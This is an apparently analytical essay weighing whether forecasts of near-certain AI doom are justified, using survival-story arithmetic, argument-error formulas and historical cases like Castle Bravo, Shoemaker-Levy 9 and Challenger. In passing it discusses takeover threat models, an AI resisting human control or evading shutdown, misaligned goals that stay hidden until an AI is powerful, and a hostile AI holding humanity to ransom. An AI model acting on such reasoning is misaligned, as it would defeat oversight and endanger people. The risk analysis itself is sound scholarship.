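Soares argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misalignment. AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of intellectual work, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several failures is enough for ruin. He thinks that most paths end in disaster and only a narrow one leads to survival, though some people he had met thought he was describing a narrow path to disaster.

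He sorts what has to go right into three groups. World conditions must allow somebody to use AI to make things safe, researchers must solve alignment, and the organisation that first builds AGI must behave well. Each group contains further requirements. The leading organisation probably needs to be several years ahead or have unusually cautious rivals. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and everyone has to avoid leaking the technology.

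If Soares could show that one of these tasks is necessary and has less than a 1% chance of success, doom would be more than 99% likely and he could ignore the rest of the list, the same advantage the physicists had. But he says that some of the tasks trade off against one another, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. People might also avoid the problem, for instance by first copying human brains into computers. So the tasks are not all necessary, and a low chance of success at one of them does not limit the chance of survival.

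Soares sees that someone could accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he agrees that success at one task is evidence of ability at the others. He thinks the common factor is humanity's general competence. He concludes that no list of problems can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. The exact lower limit is the chance that he is wrong multiplied by the chance that a competent humanity would survive. If he has a 10% chance of being wrong and a competent humanity has an even chance of survival, doom cannot be more than 95% likely. For doom to reach 99%, the chance that he is wrong would have to be at most 2%.

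His main evidence of incompetence is how the US government handled COVID, including a ban on private testing. That is a good reason not to assume that a frightening accident would make governments act sensibly. But researchers also developed effective vaccines within a year during the same pandemic. The response to COVID is therefore weak evidence for being 98% sure how every government and company will treat a different danger. It supports Soares's "more than 90%" better than it would support 99%.

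### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is more systematic. It describes four "survival stories", or ways humanity could be saved, rather than what would have to happen for AI to destroy it.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
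- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. They compare calculating its probability to tossing four biased coins, one for each route to survival. Humanity tosses each coin only if all the earlier ones landed tails, and it perishes only if all four land tails. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first route fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Since each chance already takes account of earlier failures, the multiplication does not assume that the routes are independent.

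Most rows of the table below come from their paper. Each percentage is the chance that a route saves humanity once the earlier ones have failed. The last row is calculated backwards from a 99% probability of doom.

| Profile | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
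| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Needed for 99% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99% |

Small disagreements about each route grow into large ones about doom. The strong optimist gives every route nine times the pessimist's chance of success, and the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies that factor to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold. The philosophers also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of success. They put the resulting probability of doom at roughly 24% to 81%, though the lower end should be about 32%.

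Cappelen and colleagues use the method mainly against optimists. Suppose someone thinks the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the probability of doom below 5%, that person must also think alignment and oversight together have more than a 75% chance of working if the plateaus fail. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties each route faces make such optimism hard to defend, and that the probability of doom is at least about 5%.

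The same arithmetic makes the doom claim just as hard to support. Someone who is 90% sure that each of the four routes would fail is very pessimistic, but can be only about 66% sure that all four would. To be 99% sure, they would have to give each route about a 99.75% chance of failing, or one chance in 400 of success. For Yampolskiy's 99.99%, that becomes one chance in 40,000. The doom claim therefore amounts to several exclusion claims, each ruling out one way of being saved, and each needs the kind of support that a physicist would want before ruling out a disaster.

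Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, thinks the survival-story method is valuable but tends to overstate the danger, because it leaves out any route to safety that nobody has thought of. In his example, the world has many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control, but the others might stop any one of them from destroying humanity. Dung compares this to how no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe, partly because nobody can do it alone and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

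Cappelen and colleagues treat such a standoff as an unusual case of oversight. Dung replies that the label doesn't matter, because if they didn't consider the standoff when they estimated the chance of oversight, their estimate is still too low. Adding a fifth route called "everything else" doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't imagined.

If there is a 99% chance that all four listed routes to survival fail, but a forgotten one has a 5% chance of saving humanity when they do, the probability of doom falls to about 94%. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed catalogue of scenarios, gives a sense of how many possibilities people can think of. Its compiler offers to add a reader's suggestion if it seems at least 0.01% likely. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% has only 0.01% left for all the futures in which humanity survives.

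Dung argues that arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite bias. They describe particular ways AI could destroy humanity and leave out any that nobody has thought of, so they give a lower bound on the probability of doom, while survival stories give an upper bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog's and Carlsmith's estimates, taken together, fail this test. The blogger's five safeguards are survival stories, so his 2.6% should be an upper bound. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% should be a lower bound, even though it only covers the period up to 2070 and the blogger sets no deadline. At least one of them has misjudged some of the steps. Dung's bounds also depend on the numbers used to calculate them, so someone too hopeful about alignment will get an "upper bound" below the true probability.

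The pessimists claim that the probability of doom is at least about 99%, so they need to establish a lower bound. Survival stories cannot supply one by themselves, however unlikely the known ones are, because there may be other ways to survive. The pessimists need a separate argument that nothing else would save us.

### Can the pessimists close each route?

Those who forecast doom have their strongest case against a technical plateau. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out that engineers can design an AI to be good at mathematics and engineering, whereas evolution never shaped human brains for either, and that software can use more computing power as it becomes available. It lists several advantages and argues that any one of them, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for an AI to outperform people quickly. This makes the argument stronger, because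 a sceptic would have to rebut every advantage. But the argument assumes an AI that can already do science at a human level, so it doesn't rule out a plateau below that level.

The pessimists don't want to rule out a ban, and Harms calls a global one MIRI's greatest hope. Both plateaus also fall outside the doom claim, because it is conditional. If alignment and oversight were the only routes to survival left, each would have to fail with a probability of about 99.5% for the probability of doom to reach 99%. But Dung's standoff between AIs is another route, as is the possibility that a superintelligence would try to defeat humanity and fail. With four routes again, each would have to fail with a probability of 99.75%.

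On alignment, the pessimists argue that good behaviour in training doesn't show which goals an AI has learned. Harms quotes an example from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI trained to paint a barn red might end up with a preference for bright colours, for approving looks or for moving its arm smoothly. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a much more capable AI. This is a strong reason not to assume that alignment has worked. To put the chance of success as low as one in 400, though, the pessimists would have to show that training almost never produces goals that people could live with. Harms describes safe goals as a small region in a vast space of possible ones. The region's small size would be enough to show this if training chose goals at random, but engineers are trying to steer towards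 it.

Humanity could also survive an AI that doesn't fully share human values. According to Cappelen and colleagues, it would be enough for the AI to have no interest in destroying humanity, perhaps because it cared only about obscure mathematics. They also give reasons to doubt that such indifference would last. An indifferent AI may still compete with people for resources or resist their control, and if one AI leaves humanity in peace, companies will go on to build another that is more useful to them. Alignment may therefore have to succeed many times. That is a good argument for a high probability of failure, but the chance of survival could still be much higher than one in 400.

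The philosophers' case against oversight comes closest to an argument that disaster is nearly certain. Every safety measure they consider depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Small risks add up, and a risk of 0.1% a year makes disaster 95% likely within 3,000 years. If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, disaster is practically certain eventually.

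The conclusion depends on that "if". If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total probability of disaster never exceeds about 18%, however long humanity waits. Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress in safety will be uneven, so each new capability may open another dangerous period before safety measures catch up. That may be true, but it is a forecast about how fast safety research will move relative to capabilities research. It also needs the correction from the election example, because people who had lived safely alongside superintelligence for 500 years would have good reason to think the yearly risk was lower than they had feared.

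There are far fewer arguments to draw on about a standoff between AIs. Cappelen and colleagues say that the balance would have to remain stable while every party grows more powerful. Harms adds that one hostile AI might hold humanity to ransom with a weapon, such as an engineered organism, that could kill all existing organic life. Whether the other AIs could prevent this depends on whether defence is harder than attack with technology nobody has seen. Each side can describe a plausible case, but neither case comes close to ruling out the other.

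The remaining possibility is that a superintelligence would lose. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares's post assumed an AI would win without even stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution, and that an AI able to hold far more in mind at once should make many discoveries that people miss. Harms adds that software can copy itself almost instantly, control machines anywhere in the world and acquire money and human allies. These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to win an open conflict, but they are weaker reasons to expect the first AI that tries to win, because it might act before it is ready.

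Harms would resist this kind of audit. He writes that the book claims everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He adds that nobody should become extremely confident after reading one book on a controversial subject. He guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though Yudkowsky dislikes giving such numbers. Harms attributes their shared pessimism to many years of looking for solutions and finding none.

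A failed search is evidence, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how strong it is. Starting from no opinion about the rate of success, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding after n failures. After twenty failed approaches, the next would have about a 4.5% chance. Getting that down to one in 400 would take 398 failures, and that covers only one further attempt, when humanity might make many. The pessimists can answer that past approaches all failed for the same underlying reason, which would doom future ones too. Their argument would then depend on that reason, and the number of failures would hardly matter.

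## How much does the chance of a flawed argument weaken each kind of claim?

A prediction of doom that depends on a single underlying reason could be wrong because that reason is mistaken. Physicists' calculations that rule out a disaster can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues worked out how much the chance of a flawed argument should change a probability. They write that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look sound, many will have hidden flaws.

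Call the catastrophe X, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the report's own figure. P(not A) is the chance of an argument error, meaning a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate. P(X|not A) is the fallback probability, the chance one would give the catastrophe if the main argument were unsound.

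Suppose the one-in-a-billion argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The chance of both is one in a million, so the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe ever happened, by far the most likely explanation would be that the argument was flawed.

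A one-in-a-million risk is tiny, but people may not want to accept it. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the population that Ord and colleagues assume, that risk amounts to 6,500 expected deaths. They ask what it would take to keep the expected deaths from the LHC below 1,000. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality had a serious error, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument for it.

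### What happens to a claim of 99%?

Ord and colleagues mostly discuss very low probabilities, but they note that doubts about an argument also lower extremely high estimates, just as they raise extremely low ones.

Suppose a pessimist's argument has an 80% chance of being sound and, if sound, makes doom 99% likely. If the fallback probability, meaning the probability of doom if the argument is unsound, is 10%, then the overall probability of doom is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%. With a fallback of 90%, it is about 97%. The table applies the same formula to other values.

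| Chance that the argument is sound | Doom if the fallback is 10% | Doom if the fallback is 50% | Doom if the fallback is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| 80% | 81.2% | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 74.5% | 94.5% |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error would barely weaken an argument for doom, so the formula doesn't penalise predictions of disaster as such. The physicists' claims survive the correction because their arguments were good and because few people would expect a collider to destroy the Earth even if those arguments failed. If a safety argument had a 20% chance of error, and the chance of disaster given an error were 10%, the risk would be at least 2%, which is too high for anyone to claim to have excluded the disaster.

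To justify a 99% forecast of doom, a pessimist needs either a very reliable argument or a high chance of doom even if the argument is flawed. Suppose a sound argument would make doom certain. The chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of survival if it is, must then be at most 1%. The argument must be about 98.9% likely to be sound if doom would still have a 10% chance without it, but only 90% likely if doom would still have a 90% chance. For Yampolskiy's 99.99% forecast, even the 90% figure requires an argument with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

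That is a demanding standard. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They expect serious flaws to be more common than retractions, because a flaw can go unnoticed.

The formula also limits what a sceptic can conclude. If the pessimist's argument has an 80% chance of being sound, the probability of doom is at least 79%, however low the fallback. Someone who puts doom at 10% must therefore think the argument has at most about a 10% chance of being sound. Saying that the pessimists might have made a mistake isn't enough to defend that figure.

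### How do careful arguments go wrong?

Ord and colleagues break the soundness of an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory is a general account, such as Newton's laws of motion. A model applies it to a particular case, such as an asteroid's path past the Earth, and the calculations work out what the model implies. A theory needs only to be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's laws will do for the asteroid but not for an electron in an atom. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that an argument is sound is:

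P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Someone who is 90% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations ends up about 80% sure of the whole argument.

Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals to see how often people miscalculate when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest that a risk analyst might make a mistake in about one simple calculation in 1,000. By their count, the 1999 argument about strangelets at RHIC has around 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far larger than the bound of 2 in a billion per year.

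The case for AI doom contains little arithmetic, so its weak points are more likely to be in its theory and model. The history of physics has examples of flawed theories and flawed models.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 4 to 8 megatons according to Ord and colleagues, 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They had counted on only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, to react, but the other, lithium-7, reacted too. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

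The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction. Ord and colleagues stress that this happened to experts in a hard science who knew how much was at stake. But the predicted yield was a best estimate, not a worst-case bound, so this wasn't a failed exclusion claim. An assumption about the bomb's fuel as pessimistic as LA-602's about nitrogen would have accounted for the lithium-7 reaction.

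### The gap in the case for RHIC

The argument from cosmic rays relied partly on the Earth's long survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such a disaster typically struck each region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would see a long past without one. RHIC had been running for five years when they published this objection.

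The objection is weak for strangelets and black holes, because those would have left traces elsewhere. None of the solar system's planets has collapsed, and astronomers can see plenty of very old stars. The objection does matter for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The change would spread at the speed of light, so it would destroy observers as soon as they could see it.

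Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a different bound. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction had reached many places. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They also assumed that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, which put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

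The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent soon found a "fundamental error" in the first published version of the correction, which he explained in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a disaster can destroy a planet only after it has formed, the planet's chance of surviving to a given age doesn't depend on when it formed, so we can't use the Earth's formation date to estimate the risk. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before its planets existed.

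Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. He wrote that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the evidence shows only that the accelerator risk is less than a tenth of the natural one. That would weaken the bound from one in a trillion to one in ten billion.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, doubts that the original reasoning had a gap. He accepts that survivors tend to see a milder history than the true rate of disasters would suggest, but argues that long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out. He concludes that the historical record is a reliable guide to the danger.

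Scholars have disputed for nearly two decades whether a well-known safety argument was flawed and, if so, how to repair it. None of their papers gives a reason to think that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. Even if one argument for safety was flawed, others still held, so the fallback probability stayed low.

### When two arguments agree and both are wrong

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a clearer example of a failed exclusion. In the 1860s Kelvin, one of Britain's most eminent physicists, treated the Earth as a solid ball that had been cooling since it was molten. The longer such a ball has been cooling, the more gradually its temperature should rise with depth. He used measurements from mines and laboratories to put the Earth's age between 24 million and 400 million years, and later favoured about 20 million. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

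Kelvin's wide range allowed for uncertainty in his measurements, much as a worst-case bound would, yet the true age is 11 times his upper limit. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), his calculation would give only 24 million to 96 million years even with today's best measurements. His mistake was to assume that the Earth is rigid all the way through. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if the interior could flow, it would keep carrying heat towards the surface. The Earth could then be two or three billion years old and still match the measured temperatures.

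Ord and colleagues attribute Kelvin's error about the Earth's age to radioactivity, a heat source then unknown, and therefore call it a failure of theory. But an article in American Scientist argues that adding radioactivity would hardly have changed his answer, because in his rigid Earth only heat from the outermost 100 kilometres could have reached the surface in 100 million years. If so, the failure was in his model, and a contemporary could find it without new physics.

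Kelvin's error also shows the limits of one of the best remedies for flawed arguments. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, because they are unlikely to all fail. Kelvin had a second argument, that the Sun could not have been shining at its present rate for more than 100 million years. It agreed with the first and made him more confident, but it was also wrong, because he didn't know that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion.

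Pessimists can use the same remedy, since a second argument for doom can keep the probability high if the first one fails. Suppose that each argument has an 80% chance of being sound and makes doom 99% likely if it is, and that doom is 10% likely if every argument fails. The chance of doom is then 81% with one argument, 95% with two independent arguments, and 98% with three. The pessimists' arguments are rarely independent, though. A fast takeover by one AI and a slow loss of control to many are different scenarios, but both would become much less likely if AI turned out to be easy to align.

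Success in debate is also weak evidence that the case for doom is sound. People who find the case persuasive may spend years refining it and preparing answers to objections, while those who find it silly work on something else. Newcomers with objections then meet people who have answered them many times. This should make people less impressed when the pessimists win an argument, but it doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong. Biologists are right about evolution, and they also have well-rehearsed answers to creationists.

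### What if the argument for doom fails?

A sceptic might set the fallback probability close to zero, because no new technology has ever wiped out humanity. This treats AI as part of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to estimate a probability from. Insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction through AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable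 theory for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Those are the two numbers in the second term of the formula, so people can only guess at them, and their guesses about the risk differ widely. In the forecasting exercise that began in 2022, AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was still 3%, while the forecasters' was 0.38%.

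No realistic track record could show that a forecaster is right to say 99.99%, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second. The rule treats an event and its opposite alike, so it would take just as many to be equally sure that the first would outscore someone who never went above 99%.

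Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. But if AI really has no reference class, we can't use the harmless record of other technologies to conclude that the chance of doom is near zero if the argument for it is flawed.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, makes a more radical objection. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks would agree on it given the evidence. The chance of an asteroid strike is canonical because new observations push everyone's estimates towards the same value. The essay argues that estimates of AI doom can't converge this way, because a framework that predicts disaster and one that predicts safety fit everything seen so far equally well.

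Evidence changes the odds between two frameworks by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one framework predicted what happened than the other. Suppose one person starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the pessimistic framework, and another starts with 1 to 9. If both frameworks predicted the events of recent years equally well, the ratio is 1 and neither person should change their mind. According to the essay, a new jump in AI abilities could even move their odds further apart, because under each framework it might count as evidence for that framework.

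Critics of the essay imagine a planet that has never suffered a large impact. If its inhabitants saw a Moon-sized object approaching, they could predict a catastrophe from ordinary physics. Likewise, the critics argue, existing knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics bears on AI, even though nobody has seen a superintelligence. The essay's author replies that everyone would agree on how a falling object behaves, but people disagree about the mechanism itself in the case of AI.

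The critics have the stronger argument here, because the frameworks also disagree about things that researchers can test now, such as whether training gives an AI the aims its makers intended. Five independent results, each twice as likely under one framework as under the other, would multiply the odds in favor of the first framework by 32, so someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 would end with odds of about 3.6 to 1.

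The essay also goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would never settle the disagreement. If a superintelligence built by present methods existed for most of that time and humanity was still in charge, the doom claim would be false. The essay's better, practical suggestion is that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign and what it would mean. One of its examples is an AI acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own.

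### Do untested projects fail by default?

Pessimists can argue for a high fallback without a reference class of extinctions. A programmer who writes an unfamiliar kind of program expects it to crash the first time, and after fixing one bug she often finds another that would have crashed it anyway. Bridges and airliners usually work because engineers have had decades of practice, but nobody has practised building superintelligence. If its developers are wrong about how it works, that is hardly a reason to expect it to be safe. Likewise, a security engineer who suspects that her company's network is insecure shouldn't feel better when told that she doesn't fully understand it.

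This is a good reply to anyone who treats uncertainty in general as a reason for optimism, because a mistaken belief about a machine seldom makes the machine work better. A leftover piece of code started the chain of failures that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

But the builders made the mistakes in these examples, whereas the fallback concerns a mistake by the pessimist. Sometimes the two go together. If the first superintelligence has a design that nobody foresaw, the pessimist's argument may be wrong in its details while the developers are even less prepared. In other cases the pessimist is wrong because alignment is easier than he thought, which makes the developers' task easier too. Suppose the pessimist is equally likely to be wrong in either way, with a 90%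 chance of doom in the first case and 10% in the second. The fallback is then 50%, and an argument with an 80% chance of being sound gives about an 89% chance of doom.

Sceptics also object that a failure need not cause extinction. The losses of the rocket and the spacecraft were expensive, but neither threatened humanity. Other faults do no visible harm for years. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in the standard library of the widely used programming language Java that went unnoticed for nine years because it affected a search routine only when the list was very large. An AI with a serious fault might be useless, or dangerous only to the people nearby, but to cause doom it would have to work well enough to defeat humanity.

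The pessimists can answer that developers are much better at noticing incompetence than bad aims. An AI that can't do its job won't sell, so its makers will fix it. Faults in its aims might stay hidden until it is powerful enough to act on them, as the search bug stayed hidden until somebody searched a long enough list. This is a serious reason to expect the remaining faults to be dangerous, but it doesn't mean that every unsafe AI could kill everyone.

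The fallback, which is the probability of doom if the main argument is flawed, equals the chance that the AI is unsafe multiplied by the chance that an unsafe AI leads to doom. If those are 90% and 50%, the fallback is 45%. With an 80% chance that the main argument is sound, the overall probability of doom is about 88%. The record of first attempts supports the 90%, but it provides very little evidence about the 50%, because none of those failures involved a machine that could resist being switched off.

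A pessimist can accept the correction and still expect disaster. He might start at 99% and then allow for helpful surprises, such as slower progress in AI, better tools for seeing what a system is doing, or governments that act sooner than he expects. Their combined chance could be 10% even if each is unlikely. If any such surprise would cut the risk to 10%, his overall probability of doom is about 90%, and his estimate of humanity's chance of survival rises from 1% to about 10%.

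## Have confident predictions of catastrophe come true?

In May 1993 astronomers announced that a comet would probably hit Jupiter the following year. Nobody had ever seen such a collision, yet within five months they were more than 99% sure it would happen, and they were right. This case is consistent with the sceptics' first premise, that the famous high-confidence results were mostly exclusion claims. But even one sound exception shows that a prediction of disaster can sometimes be about as secure as a proof of safety. Other confident predictions have failed badly, and comparing them with the comet prediction helps show when such confidence is justified.

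### A comet and an asteroid

Carolyn and Gene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, in March 1993. It had already broken into about 20 fragments, and it turned out to be orbiting Jupiter. *The orbital motion and impact circumstances of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9* describes how Chodas and Yeomans, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated the chance of a collision. The October 1993 figure in the table comes from *The Discovery and Early Study of Shoemaker-Levy 9*.

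The table also covers 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that astronomers discovered in December 2024. For a few weeks it seemed to have a real chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The figures for the asteroid come from the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

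| Comet: date of estimate | Chance of hitting Jupiter | Asteroid: date of estimate | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1993 | about 50% | 27 January 2025 | 1.2% |
| a few days later | 64% | 18 February 2025 | 3.1% |
| a week after that | 95% | 19 February 2025 | 1.5% |
| 18 October 1993 | over 99% | 23 February 2025 | 0.004% |

The asteroid's 3.1% chance of impact was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained at the time that a rise was to be expected, because as astronomers narrow down where an asteroid will be, the Earth fills a larger share of the remaining region.

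Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line 80 Earths long, and the Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%. If they shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. A 3.1% risk therefore means there is about a 97% chance that later observations will rule out a hit, so the collapse of the estimate in February 2025 was the likely outcome.

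When the asteroid then faded from view, it had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, and that a more precise estimate of its orbit takes it past the Moon at a distance of 22,900 kilometres. According to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), the new data rule out a collision with the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

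For the comet, the range of possible paths narrowed to ones that hit Jupiter. A Caltech article from before the impact gave a path that would pass within 37,000 kilometres of the planet's centre. Jupiter's radius at the equator is 71,400 kilometres, so the comet would still have hit if the calculated path had been wrong by 30,000 kilometres. The forecast was secure for the same reason we can be sure that the lift with 23 passengers is overloaded, which is that the conclusion holds even under the most favourable assumption.

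The astronomers still made many errors. In November 1993, measurements of individual fragments moved the predicted impact times about 18 hours earlier, and observations in December moved them almost another day. Even the final predictions were about seven minutes early on average, probably because of errors in the catalogues of star positions. But Chodas and Yeomans knew each fragment's path much better than its position along that path, and an error in that position changes when a fragment hits, not whether it does. The astronomers knew much less about what the collisions would look like, and the brightness of the main infrared flares surprised them.

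Nobody on Earth could affect the comet. Astronomers had tested the law of gravity on planets, moons and other comets for centuries, and the impact followed from the orbit in a single step. Under those conditions a prediction that a catastrophe will happen can be almost certain, so such predictions can sometimes be as secure as proofs of safety. The sceptics are still right, in their third premise, that a worst-case bound is hard to reverse into a prediction of catastrophe, because few disasters are as simple as a falling comet.

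### What did the Challenger engineers know?

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) when Challenger launched the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that keep hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, because cold rubber is stiff and takes longer to close a gap. At the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), more hot gas had got past a seal than on any other flight. The engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

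Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows that they could prove little more than that. During a conference call with NASA, someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. Bob Lund, the vice-president who had presented it, testified that they had looked for a way to prove the motor would fail and hadn't found one. Challenger launched on 28 January and broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The Commission traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right-hand booster.

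Boisjoly had predicted this kind of accident six months earlier. In a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he called it a "jump ball", or toss-up, whether a joint would hold if the first of its two seals failed. He expected a catastrophe if a joint gave way, but didn't claim to know that one would.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that the seals would all fail, because five of them had held. Each of the two boosters had three joints of this kind, and the failure of any one could destroy the shuttle. If each joint independently had an 11% chance of failing, the chance of disaster would have been about 50%, even though any particular joint would probably have held. For disaster to be 99% likely, each joint would have needed a 54% chance of failing, and the engineers had no data to support that figure.

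Earlier flights also gave the engineers little reason for certainty. In July 1985 NASA made the O-ring problem a formal obstacle to further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six consecutive flights, all of which returned safely. Anyone who had predicted disaster before each of the seven launches would have been wrong six times. The engineers fought harder to stop the seventh because the cold made it different.

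*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) uses the Challenger disaster to set a standard for heeding warnings. It reports that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers whom Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights, or about 1 in 68, killed their crews, so the engineers were far closer than the managers. A pessimist who puts the chance of AI doom at 10% or 50% can fairly cite the engineers, but their estimate is not a precedent for a forecast of 99%.

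### When people can respond

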